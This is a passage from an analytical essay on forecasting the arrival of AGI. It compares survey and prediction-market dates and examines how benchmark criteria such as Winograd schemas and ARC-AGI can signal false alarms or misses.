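and the date for occupations should be the same or earlier. Someone could object that a job is more than a list of tasks, because a nurse also has to decide what to do next and notice when a plan has gone wrong. But those are tasks too, and it is hard to see why they would take machines another 69 years.

The pattern has appeared in all four surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the first survey, called the two questions "logically similar". The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the survey.

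| Survey | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts published the last survey in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, so the 2042 date reflects what respondents thought almost two years before publication. The analysis covered 1,580 respondents. The gap was the smallest of the four, though still longer than most careers. Portfolio reports that the researchers remain unsure what causes it.

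The averages depend on fitted curves, which could exaggerate a difference. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to what people had typed into the 2023 survey. Some respondents gave the number of years until an event would reach a set probability, and others gave the probability of the event within a set number of years. These are the median answers:

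| What the survey asked for | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

The contradiction is just as clear without the curves. The median researcher in one group gave machines a 30% chance of being able to do every task within 20 years, while the median researcher in the other gave them a 2% chance of being able to do every job by then.

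But averaging people's answers affects how large the gap between tasks and occupations looks. At a 10% chance, Grace and colleagues' dates are only ten years apart (2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations). At an 80% chance, Adamczewski's recalculation with their method gives 2110 and 2843. Some people think automating every job is close to impossible, and their answers keep the average below 80% for centuries.

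Adamczewski also found that respondents were split about occupations. For 2080 and 2100, many respondents' curves were near zero and many others were near 100%, with fewer in between. The 2116 date is therefore a poor guide to what a typical researcher believes. Respondents may have disagreed about AI or understood "all occupations" differently.

### What could cause the gap

The two versions differed in more than their definitions. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. In principle, researchers who expected a war or a collapse could have given later dates for occupations for that reason.

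This would require extreme pessimism. The mean answer for a 20-year period was 34.7% for tasks and 12.3% for occupations. Suppose that a disruption would rule out automation in that period, and that the chance without one is 34.7% for both. If $d$ is the chance of a disruption, then

$$(1-d) \times 34.7\% = 12.3\%$$

which gives $d$ of about 65%. Researchers would have to think that a disaster was more likely than not to stop science within 20 years. Some may think so, but it is an unlikely average for people planning careers in research.

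The order of the questions may be a better explanation. Before asking for a date for all occupations, the survey asked people about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. It also asked them to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, ahead of the sciences with 77. Respondents had therefore just thought about a job they expected to be hard to automate when they gave a date for all of them.

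Nobody asked the group that forecast 2047 to think of the hardest task. "Every task" includes it, but a respondent in a hurry may think of typical office work. If so, 2047 is too early for the survey's question, and the later date is the more considered answer. The later date could also be too late, because a vivid example of a difficult job can make people too cautious. The experiment shows that the answers are inconsistent, but not which group was closer to the truth.

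Grace and colleagues also suggest two ways respondents may misread the questions. They may picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". They may also answer when companies will replace workers, despite the instruction to consider feasibility. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, misreads the occupations question in this second way, describing it as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

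Adoption could explain some delay, but probably not this much. Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, questions whether researchers expect AI that does everything better than people to go unused for several generations. The machines would also be better and cheaper at AI research, so it would be odd if the remaining obstacles lasted until the next century.

To separate these causes, AI Impacts would have to change one feature at a time, for instance by asking about tasks after the same list of jobs. Until someone does this, the 69-year difference reflects the combined effect of the definition and the other differences in how the questions were asked.

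### Asking for a year or a probability

The same survey shows how much an answer can change when the definition stays the same. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that machines could do every task. The other half estimated the chance that machines could do so within 10, 20 and 40 years.

The 50% date was 17 years away for people who named years and 34 years away for people who named probabilities. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally and got a headline date of 2047. Using only one format with the same population of researchers would have produced a date of about 2040 or about 2057.

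Question format can't account for the gap between tasks and occupations, since the survey asked about each in both formats. But the effect of format helps show how large that gap is. In the raw answers from people who named years, the median was 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations, a difference of 50 years. Changing only the format moved the date for tasks by 17 years.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the group keeps all these versions because earlier surveys had shown that answers depended on which one was used. This is good practice, but it gives people several published dates to choose from. Adamczewski found that the task date had been reported far more widely than the later occupation date. Readers who know only the task date would have no reason to expect that a similar question gave a date in the next century.

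He recommends combining the two sets of answers, which puts the 50% date at 2073. This prevents selective quotation, but 2073 is a compromise between inconsistent answers, and neither group gave it. His suggestion to report a range, from a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103, is more useful because it shows how uncertain the combined forecast is. He would show the researchers' disagreement separately. The middle half of their individual curves put the chance by 2048 between 1% and 60%.

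### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus's questions on general AI are a weaker test because nobody assigned forecasters to them at random. On July 26, 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed a median forecast of August 23, 2028 for the first "weakly general" system (question 3479) and October 2032 for the first "general" one (question 5121). About 1,800 people had answered question 3479, and about 1,900 had answered question 5121.

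The later question has harder conditions, including the model car, so one person could consistently give both dates, just over four years apart. Without the headlines, someone might even read the gap as a forecast that robots will be about four years behind chatbots. But we can't attribute the whole gap to the definitions, because the two groups of forecasters may differ, and some people may have last updated one answer long before the other.

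A single pair of dates also doesn't show how much the forecast for each question changes over time. In March 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had 1,581 forecasters and a median forecast 19 months away.

| Date of reading | Median for question 3479 | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| March 2, 2025 | October 14, 2026 | 19 months |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | 24 months |
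| July 26, 2026 | August 23, 2028 | 25 months |

The median moved 22 months later in less than 17 months. Most of that shift could have happened without forecasters becoming more pessimistic about AI. Suppose they always think that the unresolved question has just under a 3% chance of resolving in the next month. The median is then always 24 months away, so it moves a month later with each month that passes without a resolution.

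Only the increase from 19 to 25 months needs another explanation. Doubts about the Atari game, or about whether anyone would test it, would be enough to account for that increase. In March 2025, the middle half of the forecasts ran from September 2025 to May 2029, so six months is small compared with the forecasters' uncertainty.

The median for question 5121 has probably moved later too. A trader commented on Manifold that Manifold and Metaculus now both expected AGI in 2030, "with different definitions though". The undated comment was on the page by May 2026, two months before Metaculus showed a date of October 2032. The different definitions matter because when two groups give the same date for events of different difficulty, the group with the harder event expects faster progress.

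### LEAP's date of 2050

In the April and May 2026 survey of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the experts' median year for AGI was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Both are at least 15 years after the date on Metaculus's question 5121.

LEAP's dates assume that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median answer for the chance of that was 80%. If one person held both median views, her chance of agreement by 2050 would be

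$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$$

or 40%. To find the date with an overall chance of 50%, she would need the year by which the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is later than 2050. Metaculus's medians need no such correction because its forecasters can put some of their probability on "after 2200". Placing 2050 beside 2032 therefore understates the disagreement.

LEAP's strict definition, which involves nearly all non-physical work, does not seem to explain the rest of the difference. The AI Impacts survey of December 2024 used a definition that was stricter in most respects. It covered every task, including physical ones, and required machines to be cheaper than people, whereas LEAP allows a system to fail at some tasks and to cost up to five times as much as a person. The AI Impacts respondents gave 2042. LEAP's experts gave a date eight years after that, even though they answered 16 months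 later, after a great deal of progress.

If the definitions explained most of the difference, the order should be reversed. However, LEAP's question also requires a majority of panelists to be convinced and the system to be on sale, which might add a few years of delay.

The choice of forecasters may matter more than the definition. AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers, while LEAP includes other kinds of experts, and Metaculus is open to anyone who wants to forecast. Their incentives also differ. Metaculus scores its users, though final scores on a question about the 2030s are years away. In 2023, AI Impacts paid researchers $50 for completing its survey, regardless of their answers.

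### The same bet on two platforms

Different groups of forecasters can give different probabilities even when the criteria stay the same. In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, Barnett (2020) asked Metaculus users about Kurzweil's Long Bet with Kapor. On October 30, 2025, 525 forecasters together gave a computer an 85% chance of passing. On November 24, two Manifold markets about the same bet stood at 52% and 55%.

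The comparison is imperfect because these readings are 25 days apart, and news in between could have changed opinions. But a 30-point fall in that time would be unusual for the Metaculus question. Its forecast had been about 88% when Manifold opened its "AGI When?" market, where traders were discussing OpenAI's o1 model, first released in September 2024. The two Manifold markets were within three points of each other, which suggests that their exact wording made little difference.

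Metaculus's 85% puts the odds at nearly six to one in favour of the computer, while Manifold's 53% puts them close to even. To move from Manifold's forecast to Metaculus's, someone would need evidence about five times as likely in a world where the computer passes as in one where it fails.

If the chance of a pass were the same every year, an 85% chance by the end of 2029 would imply a median date about a year and a half away, and a 53% chance would imply one almost four years away. The real chances are probably less even, since most of the attempts may come close to the deadline. But as a rough guide, changing the platform can move the median by around two years with no change in the definition, which is about half the gap between Metaculus's two questions on general AI.

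The October copy of Metaculus also lets us compare different definitions on the same platform. The median forecast for Barnett's own long, informed, adversarial Turing test was May 10, 2029, and the upper quartile was October 2033. Linear interpolation between those dates gives about a 54% chance that an AI passes the test by the end of 2029.

| Chance of a pass before 2030 | Metaculus | Manifold |
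|---|---|---|
| The Long Bet | 85% | 52% and 55% |
| Barnett's test | About 54% | No comparable figure |

Changing the test on Metaculus lowered the forecast by about 31 points, and so did moving the Long Bet to Manifold. The close match is a coincidence, and only 175 people had answered Barnett's question about his own test. But the size of the Manifold drop is a good reason to be cautious when someone compares questions on two platforms and attributes the difference to the definition.

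Part of the gap between Manifold and Metaculus may come from how they reward their users. A Manifold trader who agrees with Metaculus could buy "yes" shares at 53 and expect to get 85 back, a profit of 60% over about four years, or around 12% a year. If she can double her play money in a month on a market about an election, she has little reason to correct this one. Metaculus users don't stake play money on their forecasts, so they give up nothing by entering 85%.

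Manifold traders may also read the bet differently from Metaculus users. Some Manifold users doubted that anyone would build a deceptive enough model and also thought that Kurzweil or Kapor might concede without a test. Metaculus users may have considered the same possibilities but given them less weight. If so, the two groups were forecasting slightly different events from the same wording.

### From 2032 to 2046

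Manifold's "AGI When?" market shows that a forecast can move by 14 years in five months while its definition stays the same. The expected year was 2032 in a copy of the page from December 14, 2025, and 2046 in a copy from May 9, 2026. Manifold uses this market for the large AGI countdown on its AI page, so visitors would have seen the change there.

The first figure may be older than it looks, because commenters on the December copy describe o1 as new and GPT-5 as unreleased, though OpenAI had released GPT-5 in August 2025. If the page had not updated, the change could have taken well over a year. The change would still be strange, because AI improved quickly throughout this period. In the month when the market displayed 2046, METR was running out of tasks long enough to measure the best models.

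Traders' doubts about whether anyone will run a proper test could justify a late date. The market's question is when a system capable of passing will exist, so strictly no test is necessary, but somebody has to decide that the system is capable. Yet these doubts can't easily explain the change, because they would have to have grown a great deal. On the copy that displays 2032, one trader was already arguing that a well-behaved AGI would be easy to detect and that building one to pass would be foolish.

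The way Manifold calculates the year is another possible cause. The displayed year is a mean, not a median:

$$E = \sum_y y \times p_y$$

where $p_y$ is the market's probability for year $y$. The last option is 2049, which traders treat as "2049 or later". A mean is sensitive to this option. If traders move 10 percentage points from 2029 to 2049, the displayed year rises by two, even if the median stays where it was. One trader noticed that the page displayed 2031 when the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 already added up to 62%, which put the median in 2029 or earlier.

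However, a difference of two years is much smaller than one of 14. To raise the mean from 2032 to 2046 in this way, traders would have to move 70 percentage points of probability from 2029 to 2049. The median must also have moved, to 2043 or later, give or take a year for rounding. A mean of 2046 is three years before the last option, 2049. If half the probability were on 2042 or earlier, that half alone would pull the mean at least 3.5 years before 2049.

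By the same reasoning, a mean of 2046 implies at most a 15% chance that a capable system will exist by the end of 2029. In November, other Manifold traders had put the chance of a pass in the Long Bet by that date above 50%. The "AGI When?" market lists the Long Bet's rules as one way to judge a high-quality test, so a pass in the Long Bet should count. Either traders had lost most of their confidence in a pass within six months, or the two prices were inconsistent.

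Thin trading would explain such an inconsistency. One user complained that this type of market had no limit orders, which are standing offers to trade at a chosen price, and that anyone selling their shares in a given year had to sell all of them at once. Without limit orders, a single trader could move the price a long way before anyone moved it back. At the time, shares in 2043 cost three times as much as shares in 2042 or 2044, which makes no sense as a belief about AI. While that user was writing, the price of 2043 jumped again, to 13%.

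The trading figures fit this explanation. Total trading rose from 650,000 to 1.1 million units of play money between the two copies, but the number of traders stayed at about 1,100. A few existing traders with large balances could have caused most of the change. The totals don't prove this, since they don't show who traded or why, but it is more plausible than traders collectively deciding that machines wouldn't hold a convincing conversation until the 2040s.

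### Asking the same people

None of these surveys and markets set out to ask the same forecasters for an AGI date under several definitions. AI Impacts randomly assigned each researcher to answer about either tasks or occupations. This makes the two groups comparable, but no researcher had to reconcile the contradictory forecasts, and one who saw both questions might have changed one of her answers.

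The follow-up to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament came closer to testing whether the definition changes the forecast, because the same people answered questions about both "transformative AI" and the jump in world output that defined it. Their answers were inconsistent, so asking one person both questions doesn't guarantee consistent answers.

In a better experiment, forecasters would each give dates under several definitions, in random order, and then see which events logically include others. They could revise their answers and explain any remaining gap. If Omar first gives 2045 for every task and 2100 for every occupation, he might move both to 2070 because he had forgotten about surgeons, which would mean the gap came from the wording. He might instead keep them apart because he thinks law and custom will protect some jobs. In that case he is still forecasting adoption, and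 the question needs to be rewritten.

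## Whether meeting the criteria means the milestone was reached

Forecasters may agree on what a question asks, and the resolver may apply its criteria perfectly, but the result can still be wrong about the milestone. This can happen in two ways:

- **A false alarm:** events meet the criteria, but the milestone hasn't happened.
- **A miss:** the milestone happens, but events don't meet the criteria.

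The 2014 announcement that Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test was a false alarm for anyone who wanted to know whether machines can think. Question 3479 could have the opposite problem, since it would not have resolved if a system could do nearly every office job but nobody had tried it on Montezuma's Revenge.

On a question with no deadline, a false alarm does more lasting damage than a miss. After a miss, the question stays open even though the milestone has been reached, and it may resolve a year or two late. A false alarm closes the question before the milestone is reached, so the platform stops collecting forecasts about it. If the question has a deadline, a miss is just as final, because the question resolves "no".

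### What a score is evidence of

Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what people use it to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI benchmarks, dividing each into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering word problems, and the metric is whether each answer exactly matches the official one. A forecasting question adds a threshold to the metric, but its headline often refers to the phenomenon, as if the task, metric and threshold made no difference.

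Bean and colleagues used 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they wanted to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who assessed the same paper agreed only moderately. Still, a question writer who picks a well-known benchmark can't assume that anyone has checked what it measures.

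It can be hard to tell from a score whether a model that met the criteria also reached the milestone. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it doesn't predict how the model will do with awkward numbers. Cohn makes a similar point about speech recognition in *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems*. A program may come within a few percentage points of human accuracy on a test and still be unable to understand speech in other settings.

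A test can also lose its validity after people start using it. An exam covers a small sample of a large subject. A student who has studied the whole subject and can answer the sample can probably answer the rest, but this may not be true of a student who has practised only the kind of question that appears in the exam. Developers can train an AI system in the same narrow way, on a much larger scale.

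Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain system has common sense. If it does, it has a 95% chance of passing a test. If $M$ means that the system has common sense and $S$ means that it passes, her belief after a pass should be

$$P(M \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid M)\,P(M)}{P(S \mid M)\,P(M) + P(S \mid \text{not } M)\,P(\text{not } M)}$$

When the test is new, a system without common sense might have a 2% chance of passing. A pass would then raise Ruth's belief that the system has common sense from 10% to 84%. Once developers have trained systems on thousands of similar problems, that chance might rise to 60%. A pass would then raise her belief only to 15%, even though the test's wording and pass mark haven't changed.

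### How AI beat the Winograd schemas

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed Winograd schemas as an alternative to the Turing test that would be easier to mark and harder to cheat. These pronoun puzzles, such as the one about the trophy and the suitcase, come in pairs with opposite answers, so a crude rule such as "choose the nearest noun" gets one sentence in each pair right and scores 50%, the same as guessing. People score close to 100%, and Levesque and his colleagues thought a machine would need common sense to match them.

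*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how systems later performed on the test. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who co-wrote the paper, had helped develop the test, so they were judging their own work. Six systems entered the only contest, in 2016, and the best scored 58% on a set of related pronoun problems. In May 2019, a system reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences, and by November another had reached 90.1%.

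These systems were language models that had learned from enormous amounts of text, and their developers then trained them further on pronoun puzzles like the ones in the test. Vid Kocijan, who built the system that scored 72.5%, was a graduate student at the time. In 2011, the researcher Ed Hovy had warned Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the challenge.

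Researchers found that a program could answer 37 of the 273 sentences from common word associations. One describes a tree that crashes through a roof and asks what the speaker has to get repaired. A program can answer "the roof" because people write about repairing roofs far more than about repairing trees. A system that got all 37 right and guessed at the others would score about 57%, so those 37 sentences can't explain a score of 90%.

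Kocijan and colleagues cite a later analysis that attributed the models' high scores to lenient scoring, subtler clues in the sentences, and knowledge that had leaked in from the training data. Correcting for these lowered the scores significantly, but the analysis covered only models with extra training on such puzzles.

*WinoWhat* (2025) reworded the sentences, which is a good test of what Cohn calls "elaboration tolerance", the idea that a small change to a problem should require only a small change to the system that solves it. Rewording nearly always lowered the models' scores, even on sentences that weren't in their training data, so memorisation can't be the whole explanation. Part of the drop may come from stricter scoring, and the models included Pythia and the first LLaMA, which are much weaker than today's.

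Kocijan and colleagues concluded that the challenge was easy for people and easy to mark, but was not an adequate test of common sense. They had assumed that machines would have to solve the puzzles the way people do. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reached a similar conclusion and compared the schemas to the Turing test, which also has weaknesses that a machine can exploit without human-level intelligence.

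Kocijan and colleagues also argued that AI in general still lacked reliable common sense. They were judging the models of 2022, and their conclusion may not hold for current ones. But if a forecasting question had asked when AI would have common sense and used 90% on the schemas as its criterion, it would have resolved in November 2019, before AI had reliable common sense by their account.

Question 3479 has a version of this problem. It names WinoGrande, a set of schemas meant to fix the old one. Its creators paid online workers to write about 44,000 problems and used software to remove those that were easy to guess. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56% of the remaining problems had lost their twin, which had protected against crude rules. Some were also badly written, such as one in which a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths because the blank "were square", which gives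 away the answer. A system called UNICORN had already scored 91.2%, above the question's 90% mark.

Charles Ortiz and others suggested in 2013 that systems should have to explain their answers. The organisers didn't require this because they had no clear way to mark explanations. Like most question writers, they chose rigour over relevance, and Kocijan and colleagues think this may have hastened the test's defeat.

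### 85% on ARC-AGI-1

The AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles to measure how well a system adapts to problems it hasn't seen. In each puzzle, the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case. Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85% on Francois* (2024) opened on July 24, 2024. Its median forecast was July 8, 2026, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from June 2025 to March 2028. The question resolved to December 20, 2024, about 18 months before the median. Only four people had answered, so their mistake is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

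The result came from o3, a model OpenAI had not yet released. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the foundation tested it on 100 private puzzles in two ways.

| Attempts per puzzle | Score | Estimated cost per puzzle | Within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | $26 | Yes |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 | No |

Only the expensive run passed 85%. It cost about $456,000 for all 100 puzzles, or $4,560 per puzzle, while a person would charge roughly $5 per puzzle. The o3 costs are estimates because OpenAI hadn't set a price for the model, and ARC Prize has revised them more than once. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded an early figure of $6,677 for a run on 400 public puzzles, but ARC Prize's page now lists $66,772 for that run.

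The foundation also offered a Grand Prize for a score of 85%, but required the system to be open source and highly efficient. OpenAI's model didn't qualify, although its score on the same benchmark was enough for Metaculus. The foundation said it would continue the competition until a system qualified.

OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles. Those puzzles are meant for training, but using them makes the score harder to interpret as a measure of adapting to new problems. ARC Prize hadn't tested a version without this training, so it couldn't say how much the training affected the score.

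Four months later, OpenAI released a different model under the same name. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported that it scored 41% or 53% on ARC-AGI-1, depending on how long it reasoned, and less than 3% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI hadn't trained the new model directly on the puzzles, had given it less computing power, and had adapted it for use in products, so the fall from 87.5% can't be attributed to any one of these changes.

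Chollet didn't count the result as AGI, writing that passing the benchmark "does not equate to achieving AGI" and that o3 still failed some very easy tasks. But he also called the result a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, which earlier models had hardly managed. The question therefore gave accurate and important information to anyone using it to follow that ability, but anyone who read it as a question about AGI, as the benchmark's name encourages, would have wrongly concluded that AGI had been reached.

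Chollet offered a different sign of AGI's arrival: people can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This is closer to the milestone than any fixed set of puzzles, and developers can't train for it in advance. But it would be hard to use in a forecasting question, because failing to find such a task doesn't prove that none exists. The criteria would have to specify who searches, for how long, and who must find the tasks easy.

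### Raising the bar

Someone who responds to two false alarms by rejecting every test once a machine passes it can never lose an argument about AI. A written test with a date prevents this, because forecasters commit to it before they know the result. A sceptic who gave o3's score a low probability gets a bad Brier score, whatever she now thinks of the benchmark.

A comment article in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that human-level AI already exists. If that is right, both of Metaculus's questions on general AI missed the milestone, since in July forecasters were still predicting when the questions would resolve. Requiring a robot to build a model car would then have delayed recognition of the milestone.

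The research firm Forrester made a similar complaint after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses independent experts of moving the goalposts from AGI towards superintelligence. Forrester has the advantage that it published its criteria 13 months earlier, in August 2025. It defined AGI as software that can pursue goals autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. It expected AGI to arrive in four stages, the first between 2026 and 2030.

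Forrester's verdict on Astra is less convincing than its dates. Forrester credits the model with building its own tools during ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle benchmark on which Astra received two very different scores. It also finds that Astra learns only within a single session, and it calls collaboration "the thin leg". It still declares that AGI is here because Astra meets the criteria for the first stage. But that stage requires only that a system work "within a specific domain under close supervision", whereas the general definition requires autonomy across domains. Forrester wrote both standards in advance, and its announcement depends on the lower one.

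Gary Marcus objected to a different claim. When Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived, Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester agrees that Huang never defined the term. Forrester and Marcus both want AGI defined before anyone judges whether it has arrived, but they disagree about which definition to use.

Forrester also accuses Marcus of changing his own definition. Marcus helped develop one that, according to Manifold's *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?*, compares AI with a well-educated adult in ten equally weighted areas of thinking and gives GPT-4 a score of 27%. Forrester says Marcus then shifted to ten requirements from a bet, some of which look more like superintelligence. The accusation would be stronger if Forrester had scored Astra on the earlier definition and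 found that it passed, but Forrester used its own criteria instead.

The timing of an objection matters. In February 2011, eight years before machines passed the Winograd challenge, Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that it would attract clever tricks that had nothing to do with understanding. ARC Prize said repeatedly in 2024, before o3's result, that its benchmark was not an acid test for AGI. Neither was changing the standard after the fact. The creators of the Winograd challenge did change their minds afterwards, but they could point to flawed sentences and to scores that fell under stricter conditions. A critic whose only evidence is that a machine passed has a much weaker case.

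In 2012, Craig Boutilier asked Morgenstern and her colleagues whether passing the schemas would be enough to convince them that a system was intelligent. Before a forecasting question opens, its writers could ask forecasters whether meeting the criteria would convince them that the milestone had been reached, and publish the answers. Anyone who later wanted stricter criteria would have to explain what had changed.

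### Putting a number on the loss

The Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is about question 5121 and resolves when that question does. The market's creator will resolve it "no" if they feel comfortable describing the system that meets 5121's criteria as AGI, and "yes" if that description seems absurd. For cases in between, the creator may settle on a probability, probably by polling a couple of AI safety researchers. As a rough guide, the creator will consider whether the system has a fundamental limitation that prevents it from running a company or developing medicines, or merely needs more computing power and resources.

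The price was 76%, which suggests that traders expected a false alarm. But the market held fewer than 200 units of play money, and a trader might wait years to collect any winnings. The price is therefore better evidence that somebody was worried about the criteria than that the chance of a false alarm is 76%.

A forecaster can put her own estimate to use with a short calculation. In the case of Nick Bostrom's declaration, the calculation went from the milestone to the substitute event. Here it goes the other way:

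$$P(M) = P(S)\,P(M \mid S) + P(\text{not } S)\,P(M \mid \text{not } S)$$

Suppose a question about a substitute event has a 60% chance of resolving "yes" by 2035. Ruth thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will exist by then if the question resolves "yes", and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Her probability of AGI by 2035 should be 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 34%. A reader who took the 60% as a forecast of AGI would have an estimate 26 points higher than hers.

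| | AGI exists | AGI doesn't exist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria met | 30% | 30% (false alarm) | 60% |
| Criteria not met | 4% (miss) | 36% | 40% |
| Total | 34% | 66% | 100% |

If Ruth applied Manifold's 76% to this question, she would lower the 50% to 24%, and her probability of AGI would fall to about 18%.

The difference between her two conditional probabilities determines how much news about the substitute should change her probability of the milestone. Here the difference is 40 points, so if the forecast for the substitute rises by 10 points, her probability of AGI should rise by 4. It would rise by the full 10 if the substitute were perfect and wouldn't change if the substitute were irrelevant.

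This works only while the conditional probabilities stay the same. Suppose a company announces that it has trained a model specially for the test, and the forecast jumps from 60% to 90%. With the old conditional probabilities, Ruth's estimate of the chance of AGI would rise to 46%. But if the announcement is no evidence about general ability, her estimate should stay at 34%. She then has to lower the chance of AGI given a pass from 50% to about 37%, because passing without AGI has become easier.

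The conditional probabilities are also forecasts, and people have less experience making them. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) collects such pairs of forecasts about catastrophic risk from AI. The blog Astral Codex Ten reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before the post. The blog also warns that a conditional forecast doesn't show causation. That matters less here, because a substitute only has to correlate with the milestone.

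### Question clusters

Another way to limit the loss is to forecast several imperfect substitutes together in a question cluster, like the one Tetlock suggested for China's intentions. The more a substitute's outcome would change a forecaster's view of the milestone, the more weight it should get. Suppose Ruth, who still gives AGI by 2035 a 34% chance, considers three events that might happen by then.

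| Event | Chance | Chance of AGI if it happens | Chance of AGI if it doesn't | Average change in her view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI passes a long, adversarial Turing test | 60% | 50% | 10% | 19 points |
| An AI keeps a company's accounts for a year without help | 30% | 90% | 10% | 34 points |
| An AI scores 90% on a set of exam questions | 90% | 36% | 16% | 4 points |

The last column averages the change over both outcomes. If the AI keeps the accounts, her probability rises by 56 points, from 34% to 90%. If it doesn't, her probability falls by 24 points. The average is 0.3 × 56 + 0.7 × 24, or about 34 points. The exam result would hardly affect her view, partly because she is already almost sure what it will be. In a weighted index, the accounts question should count about nine times as much as the exam.

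Karger and colleagues add that the events in a cluster should be closely related to the milestone but not to each other. If the same improvement in language models would produce both the Turing test and exam results, Ruth would learn little from the second after seeing the first. Adding up their effects would count the same evidence twice.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published a worked example. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, wanted to know which of three descriptions of 2025 was most likely:

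- **Tense Economic-Security Balance:** US–China tensions rise and the AI industry booms.
- **Virtually Integrated:** tensions ease and the AI industry booms.
- **Domestic & Securitized:** tensions rise and the AI industry declines.

Page and colleagues listed trends that would precede each one and found statistics to represent the trends. For tensions, they used US–China trade, visas for Chinese citizens, American opinion of China, and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace. They then asked forecasters on CSET's platform, Foretell, to predict the statistics. Foretell had about 1,000 registered users, mostly graduate students in relevant fields.

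They compared each forecast with a projection from past data. Their measure of surprise is

$$\text{trend departure} = \frac{\text{crowd forecast} - \text{projection}}{\text{width of the projection's 95\% confidence interval}}$$

with the sign reversed for statistics, such as trade, where a fall supports the trend. The crowd expected trade of $505 billion in 2021, which was $142 billion below the projection. The interval was $156 billion wide, so the departure was 0.9. The simple average for the four statistics on tensions was 0.6. Giving trade half the weight and the airspace incursions a tenth would have raised it to 0.8.

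| Trend | Departure | Tense Economic-Security Balance | Virtually Integrated | Domestic & Securitized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising US–China tensions | 0.6 | For | Against | For |
| More Pentagon investment in AI research | 0.2 | For | Against | For |
| More commercial investment in AI research | 0.2 | For | For | Against |
| More migration of skilled workers | −0.3 | Not used | For | Against |
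| More remote work in technology | 5.2 | Not used | For | Against |

Page and colleagues judged the two scenarios with rising tensions to be nearly tied, with the one in which the AI industry booms slightly ahead. They did not combine the trends into a score for each scenario because they thought this would magnify any mistakes in choosing and weighting the trends.

They were right to be careful. A simple average of the last three columns, counting "against" as negative, gives 0.33 for Tense Economic-Security Balance, 0.86 for Virtually Integrated and −0.86 for Domestic & Securitized. Virtually Integrated, the scenario they considered least likely, would have scored highest by a wide margin, entirely because advertisements for remote software jobs surged in the first year of the pandemic. A large surprise in one statistic can outweigh all the others unless each is weighted by how much it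 bears on the outcome.

CSET's *Crowd performance analysis* looked at the first 16 such questions to resolve and found early signs that forecasters could tell when a statistic would depart from its trend. However, accurate forecasts of visas and trade don't show that the chosen statistics and their weights are a good measure of tension, and no scoring rule tests this.

People can also disagree about the weights when they agree about the forecasts. In a later project, CSET surveyed 17 people about the future relationship between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley. Nearly half of those who expected it to improve thought that a stronger US technology sector would help, while none of the others did. A forecast of rapid growth in the sector would therefore have made some respondents more optimistic about the relationship without changing the views of the rest.

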